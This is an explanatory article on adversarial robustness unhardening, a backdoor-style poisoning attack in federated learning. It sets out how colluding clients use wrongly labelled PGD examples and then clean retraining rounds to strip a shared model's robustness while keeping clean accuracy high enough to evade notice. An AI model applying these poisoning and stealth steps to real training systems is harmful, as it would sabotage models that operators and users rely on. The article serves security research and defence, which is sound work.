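# Adversarial robustness unhardening: backdoor attacks that remove a federated model's resistance to adversarial examples

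## Federated learning, adversarial examples and poisoned updates

Adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU) is an attack on federated learning, in which many parties train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Such a model can learn to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make it give a wrong answer. In an ARU attack, a few of the parties submit updates that remove this resistance. The model still handles ordinary inputs well, so the change is easy to miss.

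Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed and named the attack in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. They posted a short version in October 2023 and presented it that December at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. On 29 June 2025 they posted a much extended version, which adds two datasets and an attack spread over many rounds of training. Their subject had received little attention. According to *Lorica* (2025), which proposes a method for training robust federated models, most work on federated adversarial training assumes that the clients are honest.

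### One round of federated learning

Kim and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard test dataset for classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cars, birds and ships. Forty clients might want to train such a classifier together without handing over their photographs. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning for situations like this one. The paper was motivated by phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect.

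At round $t$ a central server holds the current global model, a long list of numerical weights written $G^t$, and sends a copy to each client. (In large systems only a random fraction of the clients takes part in any one round.) Client $i$ trains its copy on its own photographs, usually for several passes, and ends up with a slightly different model $U_i^{t+1}$, which it sends back. The server then averages what it has received:

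$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\gamma_i}\left(U_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, in the notation of Kim and colleagues. The weight $1/\gamma_i$ is client $i$'s share of all the training examples in the round, so the weights add up to one. If $n$ clients hold equally many examples, every $\gamma_i$ equals $n$, so with forty clients, a client that changes one of its model's parameters by 1 changes that parameter in the global model by 1/40. This dilution gives some protection against a single bad client, but a client that knows $\gamma_i$ can undo it by multiplying its change by $\gamma_i$ before sending it, which is the idea behind model replacement.

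McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks produces a usable model, using two classifiers of handwritten digits. The average performed poorly when the classifiers had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights and then trained on separate data, it did much better on the full training set than either classifier alone. FedAvg always works from a common start, since every client begins the round with $G^t$.

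Clients usually hold different kinds of data as well as different amounts. One phone may have mostly photos of cats, and another mostly photos of ships. Federated data are therefore typically non-i.i.d., meaning that the samples are not all drawn independently from the same distribution. To imitate this on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues divide the images among clients at random, using a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter $\zeta$ they set to 0.4; lower values make the split more uneven. Uneven data help an attacker because honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious one stands out less.

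Privacy measures also help the attacker. An update can reveal much about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a separate weight for each word, where the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user has typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation uses cryptography to give it this sum and nothing more about any single client. In the simplest version, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the total. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to protect against a prying server and assumed that users follow it honestly. The protocol also hides a dishonest user's update, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit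 and colleagues, 2018) points out that this makes poisoning easier, because the server can neither spot an odd update nor trace it to its sender.

### Adversarial examples

Suppose the trained classifier correctly labels a photograph $x$ as a car. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model, with weights $\theta$, does at giving $x$ its correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$, but an attacker can raise it by changing $x$ while $\theta$ stays fixed.

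The change must be small enough that a person wouldn't notice it. A perturbation budget $S$ defines which changes the attacker may make, usually by limiting their size in the $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ norm. An $L_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. An $L_2$ budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over the whole picture. Kim and colleagues use $L_2$ throughout, with a budget of 4 for attacks on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Spread evenly, a budget of 4 lets each number change by about 0.07, which is 7% of the full range if the values run from 0 to 1.

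The usual way to find a damaging change within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. Starting from the original image, or from a random point close to it, the attacker repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

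For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$, given by sgn, is the direction that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ replaces it with the nearest image within the budget. After some steps, the photograph still looks like a car to a person, but an undefended classifier will usually misclassify it.

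The sign step suits an $L_\infty$ budget. For $L_2$, an attacker can instead divide the gradient by its $L_2$ length, as *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) does. Kim and colleagues print the sign step and report ten steps of size 0.01. A sign step that moves all 3,072 values by 0.01 has an $L_2$ length of about 0.55, so eight steps in a constant direction are enough to reach the budget of 4. With the divided gradient, ten steps of length 0.01 would move the input by at most 0.1, a fortieth of the budget, so the test would be very weak.

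Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times per image from random points within the budget, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This remains a conjecture, though *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) ranks it as the strongest attack of its kind, and attributes this partly to how few people are looking for stronger ones.

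To compute the gradient, an attacker needs the model's structure and all its weights. This white-box access is hard to get when the model is on somebody else's server, but every client in federated learning has it, because the server sends out the model for training. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies clients who use this access to attack other clients, for instance to get messages past a jointly trained spam filter. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that federated models are as vulnerable to adversarial examples as models trained in one place.

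All this work measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Robust accuracy means little unless one knows which attack was used and how much it may alter each image. In the 2023 version of the ARU paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by plain FedAvg had a clean accuracy of 84% and a robust accuracy of 15%. Federated adversarial training, in which clients also train on correctly labelled adversarial examples, raised robust accuracy to 66% and lowered clean accuracy to 78%.

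### Poisoning, trigger backdoors and unhardening

PGD alters the input after training has ended. The standard term for such attacks is evasion, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists them separately from poisoning attacks, which happen during training and change the model itself. In federated learning, an attacker can poison a client's data, for example by mislabelling photographs, or directly send whatever weights it likes. Sending weights directly takes far fewer malicious participants. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious ones to make their planted behaviour work half the time, but would have needed 400 if they had only tampered with data.

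What the attacker gains depends on the kind of poisoning. Crude poisoning damages the shared classifier in general, so that it labels cars as ships and ships as frogs. *CARVY-FL* (2026) points out that this visibly lowers accuracy on clean data, so the operators can react or retrain.

A trigger backdoor is much harder to notice. The malicious client trains its copy on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs mixed with photographs of cars that have a small yellow square in one corner and the label "bird". If the change survives averaging, the shared classifier labels cars with the yellow square as birds and classifies photographs without the square as before. The attacker has to choose both the pattern and the wrong label before training ends. More recent versions hide the pattern better. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the trigger is a pair of realistic black sunglasses that an image-editing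 model adds to people's faces.

After unhardening, the same classifier still labels ordinary photographs correctly, and it has no trigger such as a yellow square. But an attacker who runs PGD on a photograph of a car, or of nearly anything, will now succeed where the hardened model would often have resisted. The attacker chooses the image and the alteration at test time, and can in principle choose the wrong label too, by taking steps that lower the loss for "bird" instead of steps that raise the loss for "car". Kim and colleagues did not measure this targeted version. All their test-time attacks are untargeted, which means that any wrong label counts as a success, so the ability to pick a label is inferred from how such attacks work in general.

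The drawback of this freedom is that an attacker must compute an alteration and get it into the input to fool an unhardened model. A trigger works every time without further computation, and a person can wear it or stick it on an object.

In the 2023 experiment, a single client attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, under the assumption, favorable to the attacker, that it already had a non-robust model to substitute. Robust accuracy fell from 66% to 16%. Clean accuracy rose from 78% to 84% because the attack also reversed the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, so an operator monitoring only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement. The strongest attacks in the 2025 version reduce robust accuracy to about 1%, which supports the claim that almost any image can be turned into an adversarial example.

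### Whether this is a backdoor

The paper's title calls ARU a backdoor attack, although the model does not respond to a trigger. ARU resembles a backdoor in that malicious clients plant the weakness during training, using a technique that Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed for backdoors, and the weakness stays hidden until someone exploits it. Kim and colleagues think of ARU as one very large backdoor, because an ordinary backdoor opens the model to a narrow set of inputs, while ARU makes every gradient-based evasion attack more effective.

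Unhardening uses no trigger pattern, but that does not settle whether it is a backdoor attack, since some backdoors work without one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, which can, for example, make a classifier label all cars with a racing stripe as birds in unaltered photographs. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) used one malicious client out of ten to make the shared model classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. In both cases, though, the attacker chose in advance which inputs should fail. *XMAM* (2022) includes this targeting in its definition of a backdoor attack, as manipulation of a model's performance on special types of data. Unhardening singles out no inputs, unless one counts all adversarial examples as a special type.

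Bagdasaryan and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples. On their account, an adversarial example exploits a model's existing boundaries between classes, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries so that the model misclassifies certain inputs. ARU falls between the two because it moves the boundaries to make adversarial examples easier to find.

A stronger complaint is that a backdoor normally serves only the person who built it, because nobody else knows the pattern, whereas anyone with a copy of an unhardened model can exploit it. An unhardened model is also very hard to distinguish from one that was never attacked or hardened. On CIFAR-10, the attacked classifier scored 84.0% on clean images and 16.0% on adversarial examples, while the plain FedAvg classifier scored 83.9% and 15.4%. If the attacked classifier has a backdoor, the plain one seems to have one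 too, as do most image classifiers in use.

Calling unhardening a backdoor attack matters in practice because some well-known backdoor defences search a model for a hidden pattern, and an unhardened model has none. One of these defences, Neural Cleanse, works only against pixel-pattern backdoors, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

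## How federated adversarial training builds robustness

An attacker can only unharden a model that somebody has hardened first. The standard way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a change $\delta$ from the budget $S$. Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $D$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network of useful size, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. The trained model resists the changes that PGD finds. Whether it resists other attacks depends on how close PGD came to the true maximum.

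Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, published what they believed to be the first study of adversarial training in a federated setting. In federated adversarial training (FAT), a client's round goes as follows:

1. The client downloads the global model $G^t$ and uses it as the starting point for its local model.
2. It takes a batch of $N$ labelled photographs and runs PGD on $K$ of them, using the gradients of its local model. The altered photographs keep their correct labels.
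3. It trains the local model on the whole batch, both the $K$ altered photographs and the $N-K$ untouched ones.
4. After enough batches, it uploads the local model.

The gradient in the third step is the sum of two parts, one for each kind of photograph:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L\left(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right)+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L\left(\theta, x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right)$$

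When $K/N=1$, the client follows the min-max objective exactly. Most people choose a lower share of adversarial examples, often one half, so that the model also trains on ordinary images. The server still averages the uploads as in FedAvg and relies on the clients to generate the adversarial examples.

### Early results and convergence problems

Zizzo and colleagues first tested an easy case. They gave 51 clients equal shares of the data, had every client take part in every round, and made half of each batch adversarial. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps, the federated model reached a robust accuracy of 35.59%, compared with 38.58% for a centrally trained model. Clean accuracy was 70.29%, compared with 75.20%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, federation lowered robust accuracy by less than two points. The largest drop was on Fashion-MNIST, which contains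 small images of clothing, where robust accuracy fell from 80.35% to 69.41%.

The next experiments used FE-MNIST, a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided among 3,500 users. Three clients trained in each round. When half or all of the examples were adversarial from the start, training was unstable and did not converge. Training worked only when clients started with a small share of adversarial examples. With a share of 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and 0.8 for the next 2,300, the model reached 33.69% robust accuracy and 72.28% clean accuracy. Raising the share to 0.5 instead gave only 27.68% robust accuracy, and waiting until round 400 to raise it slowed convergence considerably. Plain FedAvg had 82.61% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

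Zizzo and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained on FE-MNIST centrally, so federation was not the only cause. The same gentle start solved it. The centralised model ended with a robust accuracy of 37.21%, only a few points higher than the federated one, but its clean accuracy was ten points higher, at 82.11%. Federation does make the problem harder to fix, because finding a good schedule takes many trial runs, which an operator who cannot see the clients' data may be unable to do.

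Uneven data create another problem, which *FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a class information gap. Suppose ten clients each hold ten of a hundred classes. A client that makes adversarial examples from its own photographs improves only the boundaries around its ten classes, but the global model has to withstand attacks involving all hundred. In *FedAPT*, clients share numerical representations of their class names, so that each client's training also reflects classes it has no pictures of. The paper applies this method to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, and reports that it improves robustness against 100-step PGD by 11.49%. The perturbation budget during training is only 1/255, an eighth of the one that Zizzo and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

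### The baselines in the ARU paper

In the June 2025 version of the ARU paper, Kim and colleagues harden models for four tasks. Three are image tasks that use MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. The image datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes, and CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities. They combine four yes-or-no attributes from CelebA (smiling, male, wearing glasses, wearing a hat) into 16 classes.

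The fourth dataset, FakeNewsNet, contains news articles that fact-checkers rated true or false. A language model turns each article into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a five-layer network classifies it. The attacks alter the embedding rather than the words. A real attacker would need to find a text that produces the altered embedding, which Kim and colleagues think is possible by inserting chosen phrases.

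On CIFAR-10, 40 clients train for 200 rounds on data that is half adversarial. They generate the adversarial examples with ten PGD steps of size 0.01 and an $L_2$ budget of 4.5. They generate new ones only every ten rounds, which saves a lot of computation but means that in between they train on examples aimed at an older version of the model. The test-time attack uses the same steps but a slightly smaller budget of 4, on the grounds that a real attacker has to be more discreet. The CIFAR-100 experiment uses 50 clients, CelebA 40 and FakeNewsNet 20. FakeNewsNet also uses much smaller budgets, 0.2 in training and 0.1 in the attack.

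These are the results when every client is honest:

| Dataset | FedAvg, clean | FedAvg, robust | FAT, clean | FAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.805 | 0.427 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.389 | 0.007 | 0.415 | 0.106 |
| CelebA | 0.801 | 0.000 | 0.809 | 0.516 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.728 | 0.380 |

Each client tests the global model on its own data, and the table gives the averages. Results vary quite a lot between clients. On CIFAR-10, FAT's robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.11.

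FAT raises robust accuracy on all four datasets, but the hardened models are not equally useful for studying unhardening. The CIFAR-10 and CelebA models have substantial robustness for an attacker to remove, whereas the CIFAR-100 model classifies only about one in ten adversarial images correctly, even after FAT.

On FakeNewsNet, the hardened baseline is more robust than FedAvg, but its accuracy under attack is 0.380, which is lower than that of a classifier that gives every article the more common label. The dataset has only two classes, so such a classifier would be right at least half the time, and altering an article could not change its answer.

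Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and it did so here on CIFAR-10 and FakeNewsNet. On CIFAR-100 and CelebA, clean accuracy rose slightly. The standard deviations measure variation across clients, not across repeated training runs, so they don't indicate whether such small gains would recur.

These figures are not comparable with those of the 2023 version, where FAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.662 under different settings. Subtracting a 2025 result from the 2023 baseline would make the attack look stronger than it was in either version.

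### How strict the test is

The ARU paper doesn't give the scale of its pixel values, so its attack budget is hard to compare with those in other work. The common budget for CIFAR-10 is an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by that much, the change has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. On the same scale, the ARU attack budget of 4 would be more than twice as large. But many training programs first divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly a quarter for CIFAR-10. A budget of 4 would then be about 1 on the original scale.

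The baseline robust accuracy of 0.427 would be surprisingly high for such a small network if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, but unremarkable if the program had rescaled them.

Ten PGD steps are also a weak test of robustness, especially for a model trained against ten steps of the same size. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked their FE-MNIST models with 100 steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy fell by a further 10–20%. They had not expected such a large drop and could not explain it.

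A stricter and now common test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a tester's poor choice of step size cannot weaken them. They use different loss functions because an attack can stall on one and succeed on another. A third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose gradient masking, in which a model seems robust only because its gradients are useless to PGD.

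The gap between a model's robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies from model to model. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a federated digit classifier with 43.4% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD and 32.9% under AutoAttack. For a CIFAR-10 model in *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the gap was less than two percentage points. The ARU baselines' accuracy under AutoAttack therefore can't be inferred from their PGD results, and Kim and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

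Testing with a stronger attack would mostly affect the scores of the hardened models. FAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.427 and could fall a long way, while FedAvg's is already 0.006. A weak test can therefore exaggerate how much robustness an attacker removes. It is much less likely to make the model left after the attack look vulnerable when it isn't, because an image that fools the model under a weak attack would also count as a failure under a stronger one with the same budget.

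### What newer work reaches

Tang and colleagues tested ordinary FAT more thoroughly. They trained VGG16, which needs much more memory and computation than MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. About 80% of each client's images came from just two classes. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the model had a clean accuracy of 79.74% and a robust accuracy of 56.76% under 20-step PGD and 55.01% under AutoAttack.

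This is about twenty points above what Zizzo and colleagues reported for the same dataset and budget in 2020, even though the data were more uneven and the test was harder. Tang and colleagues used the 2020 federated method as their baseline, so the network and training settings probably account for most of the gain. Accuracy remains low on harder tasks. On Caltech-256, which has larger photographs in 256 classes, the same method reached 46.56% on clean images and 18.36% under AutoAttack.

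*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures, but for an easier test, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on its own local model and hopes that they also fool other clients' models. The defence combines adversarial training with an input filter. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a weighted sum of simple patterns, and learns during training which weights to reduce.

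Xiong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 evenly among clients and used a VGG11 network. Robust accuracy was between 78% and 84% with ordinary FAT, depending on the attack, and between 80% and 85% with their defence. Without adversarial training it was below 1%. These were transfer attacks, which a model can withstand while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. They report no attacks of that stronger kind and no AutoAttack results. An attacker who exploits an unhardened global model would normally have its weights, so these figures give little indication of how robust the model would be against such an attacker.

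When they used a Dirichlet split to distribute data unevenly among clients, the robust accuracy of ordinary FAT fell to between 45% and 49%, and their defence reached 50% to 54%. According to their theoretical analysis, adversarial examples should transfer less well between clients whose data differ, which ought to help the defenders. But the uneven data evidently harmed training more than it weakened the attacks. Clean accuracy under FAT fell less, from 93.53% to 86.14%, so the loss was mainly in robustness.

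### Robustness on weak devices

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. A client that makes ten-step examples from scratch for every batch, and trains only on those, does roughly eleven times the usual work. According to Hong and colleagues, adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as standard training. A phone that can handle ordinary federated learning overnight may be unable to handle adversarial training.

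Memory is another obstacle because robust classifiers need large networks. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a small network that needed a fifth of the memory nearly matched VGG16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (54.33% against 56.76%), but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. On Caltech-256, both its robust and clean accuracy were lower than VGG16's. Devices without enough memory can move parts of the large network to storage and back, but in adversarial training they must repeat this at every PGD step. In *FADE*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already judged large-scale FAT infeasible on devices with little memory and computing power.

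Tang and colleagues proposed FedProphet in 2024 to reduce the memory and time that adversarial training requires. It cuts VGG16 into seven pieces, which clients train one after another. Each piece gets a temporary output layer, and the client attacks the piece's input instead of the original image. This reduces the memory needed by 80%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 59.22%, slightly higher than with ordinary federated adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 77.79%, slightly lower. Training was between 1.9 and 10.8 times faster, depending on the dataset and the mix of devices.

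Clients using large pre-trained models can also save memory by training only a small number of parameters. In *Lorica*, freezing nearly all of a vision transformer's 292 million parameters and training 1.15 million extra ones reduced memory use from 11.4 to 3.3 gigabytes without reducing robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That comparison involved a single client, so it does not show that the robustness would survive averaging, and 3.3 gigabytes is still a lot for a phone.

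Hong and colleagues asked whether clients with enough computing power for adversarial training could pass its benefits to clients with too little. Their method relies on batch normalisation, a common layer that subtracts a mean from the numbers inside the network and divides the result by a standard deviation. Adversarial images produce different means and deviations from clean images, even when the pictures look identical to a person. The clients that train adversarially therefore keep two sets of these statistics, one for each kind of image.

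A weak client never makes adversarial images, so it has only clean statistics. The server estimates the client's adversarial statistics by averaging those of the strong clients, giving more weight to those whose clean statistics resemble the weak client's. The weak client then trains on clean images only, passing them through the network once with its own statistics and once with the borrowed ones, which it keeps fixed. The second pass adjusts the rest of the network to the borrowed statistics. This roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training but still takes much less than PGD.

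Hong and colleagues tested this on digits from five sources, divided among 50 clients. Robust accuracy was 62.0% when all clients trained adversarially and 55.8% when only 20% did. Under AutoAttack, the method had a robust accuracy of 48.3%, compared with 32.9% for adversarial training with plain averaging, so its robustness was not just an artefact of a weak attack.

The method has done less well on harder images. Tang and colleagues tested it in experiments where most clients lacked the memory for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was high at 84.81%, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 39.82%, about 15 points below that of ordinary FAT. On Caltech-256, its AutoAttack accuracy was zero. Sharing statistics can spread robustness from a few strong clients, but it has not reliably replaced adversarial training by the others.

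This shortage of computing power is also relevant to unhardening. Kim and colleagues warn that a model is easier to attack when some clients cannot run adversarial training. They found that, in this case, robust averaging rules reduce the model's robustness even when every client is honest.

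## How attackers turn a robust model into a non-robust one

Before attackers can unharden the shared model, they need another model to put in its place. This replacement, $R$, must fail on adversarial examples but handle ordinary photographs well enough that nobody notices the swap. Kim and colleagues state these requirements as an optimisation problem with a constraint. In the notation of the min-max problem above, the attackers look for weights $\theta$ that solve

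$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]\le H$$

The attackers want to maximize the average loss on adversarial examples, subject to the stealth condition that the average loss on clean inputs stays at or below a threshold $H$.

Without the stealth condition, the problem would be trivial, because a model with random weights gets nearly every input wrong, altered or not. Crude poisoning, such as training on flipped labels or sending random noise, lowers robust accuracy in the same way but breaks the condition.

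A strict $H$ would require $R$ to perform about as well on clean inputs as the model it replaces, while a loose one would allow a drop that an operator might notice. The experiments report accuracy instead of loss, so the reader has to judge whether the clean accuracy after an attack would look normal.

### A direct conflict with the honest clients

Attackers maximise the same adversarial loss that honest clients minimise in federated adversarial training. Honest clients also train on unmodified images, and the attackers have no reason to oppose this, since they too need a model that classifies such images correctly.

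A trigger backdoor causes much less conflict. Honest clients have few or no photographs of cars with a yellow square in the corner, so their training has little direct effect on how the model classifies such pictures. The same weights can give the honest clients an accurate classifier and the attacker a hidden rule about yellow squares. Honest training may still gradually erase the rule, but only as a side effect.

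In adversarial training, honest clients train on adversarial examples, the kind of input that the attackers want the model to get wrong, so no set of weights can do well for both sides. Every round of honest training after an attack also raises robustness again, so attackers have to attack late in training or keep attacking.

### Extracting a non-robust model

The 2023 experiment assumed that its single attacker already had a suitable $R$, trained by plain FedAvg. Kim and colleagues themselves call this assumption unreasonable. A few colluders would find it difficult to train such a model from scratch because they hold little data. If the data were spread evenly, five of forty clients would have an eighth of it.

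The colluders have the global model, which has learned from all forty clients' data. ARU-Extract, the method Kim and colleagues propose, retrains this robust model until it is no longer robust.

Each colluder runs PGD on some of its photographs, as an honest client would, but gives them wrong labels. If the model classifies an altered car as a bird, the colluder labels it "bird". The colluders jointly train the model on these altered photographs for several rounds, updating the labels to match the model's predictions as it changes.

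In the 2025 version, extraction on CIFAR-10 lasts ten rounds. For the first five, half of the data is perturbed. For the last five, the colluders train only on clean, correctly labelled photographs to recover accuracy. The schedule is the same for CelebA, but the perturbed share is 30% for CIFAR-100.

A model that fits this data might label a photograph "car" and the altered copy "bird". The boundary between the two classes must then pass between two images that are no further apart than the perturbation budget, so an attacker with that budget can push the photograph across it. A model that fitted every photograph and an altered copy of each would have perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy on those photographs, which is what the attackers want.

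PGD doesn't always succeed against a hardened model. In the 2025 baseline, the CIFAR-10 classifier still classified about 43% of altered test images correctly. If a colluder labelled such an image with the model's answer, the label would be correct, and training on the image would harden the model further. Kim and colleagues specify that the labels are incorrect, so the colluders presumably leave these images out or alter them more.

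The method needs no unusual computing power, since honest clients in a hardened system already run PGD.

### What extraction achieved and what it cost

In the 2023 version, five of the forty clients ran extraction for 50 rounds. The table compares the result with the honest baselines and with the attack that used a ready-made FedAvg model.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
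|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 0.839 | 0.154 | 0.539 | 0.169 |
| FAT, no attack | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.428 |
| FAT, attacked with a FedAvg model | 0.840 | 0.160 | 0.538 | 0.161 |
| FAT, attacked with extraction | 0.667 | 0.068 | 0.340 | 0.120 |

Extraction left less robustness than the ready-made model did, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 points on CIFAR-100 compared with FAT. Kim and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which seems to understate it. On CIFAR-100, the model lost about three in ten of the hardened model's correct answers, and an operator who monitored clean accuracy at all would probably notice.

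In the 2023 experiments, the attack easily met the stealth condition with the ready-made model, which attackers wouldn't have, but it was conspicuous with a model they could make.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the perturbed data made the extracted model's boundaries more fragile than those of a FedAvg model. But lower clean accuracy can also lower robust accuracy, because the model has fewer correct answers to begin with. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of correct answers that survive an attack. On CIFAR-10 this share is 10% for extraction and 18% for FedAvg, which supports their suggestion. On CIFAR-100 it is 35% for extraction and 31% for FedAvg, so there the extracted model was less accurate overall but not more fragile.

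The shorter 2025 schedule, which ends with rounds of clean training, is meant to limit the damage to clean accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' plots, clean accuracy generally rises with the number of colluders, while robust accuracy is low however many there are. A few clients apparently have enough data to remove robustness but not always enough to keep the model accurate, so a very small group might unharden the model without being able to hide the attack.

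The main table of one-shot attacks in the 2025 version again uses a FedAvg-trained model as $R$. The low robust accuracies in that table show how much harm a good replacement model does, but they are not evidence that the colluders could have extracted an equally good one.

Extraction worked less well on FakeNewsNet, which has only two labels. Kim and colleagues note that the retrained model can degenerate to 50% accuracy, no better than random guessing. The attackers instead trained a new model from scratch on their own articles, and data from three of the twenty clients was enough to produce a usable non-robust model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimensionality of the data, since each article is a fairly short list of numbers. On harder tasks, a few clients' data may not be enough for this approach.

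### Why robustness goes before accuracy

Kim and colleagues attribute extraction to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose an earlier ability when it trains on new data that don't require it. On their account, the model overfits to the manipulated photographs and loses its robustness within a few rounds. This raises the question of why the model loses robustness so much faster than it loses the ability to recognize cars.

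Robustness is easier to lose than clean accuracy, partly because it is a stricter requirement. A photograph counts toward clean accuracy if it is on the correct side of the boundary between classes, but it counts toward robust accuracy only if it is also far enough from the boundary that no change within the perturbation budget can move it across. If retraining shifts the boundaries slightly, many photographs will still be on the correct side but too close to a boundary to be classified robustly.

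Other work supports the idea that robustness is easy to lose, even without wrong labels. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier that had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They divided the network into 17 blocks, replaced the weights of the last few blocks with fresh ones, and retrained those blocks on clean photographs while keeping the rest fixed. Retraining only the final layers preserved robustness and even raised it slightly, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. A hardened CIFAR-100 classifier behaved the same way.

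This experiment shows that training on clean data does not rebuild robustness. The loss of robustness here is not quite forgetting, because replacing the weights had already erased what those blocks had learned. Fine-tuning, in which the whole network continues training from its existing weights, is closer to extraction. Shafahi and colleagues found that a hardened network fine-tuned on a new task did not always stay robust, and they too describe this as forgetting. They could preserve the robustness with methods from lifelong learning, which studies how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones, but attackers have no reason to use such methods.

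If clean training alone can remove the model's robustness, the colluders' wrong labels may be unnecessary or may only speed up the loss. Retraining the hardened model on only the colluders' clean photographs, for the same number of rounds, would show how much the wrong labels contribute.

Robustness can also decline during adversarial training, even when every label is correct. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares ResNet-18 classifiers at their most robust with the same classifiers at the end of training. On a substantial fraction of test images, the classifiers resisted 20-step PGD at their peak but not at the end, although they still classified the unaltered images correctly. The paper attributes this to overfitting, in which the model keeps the features it needs for clean images but also memorises noise in the training data that an attacker can exploit.

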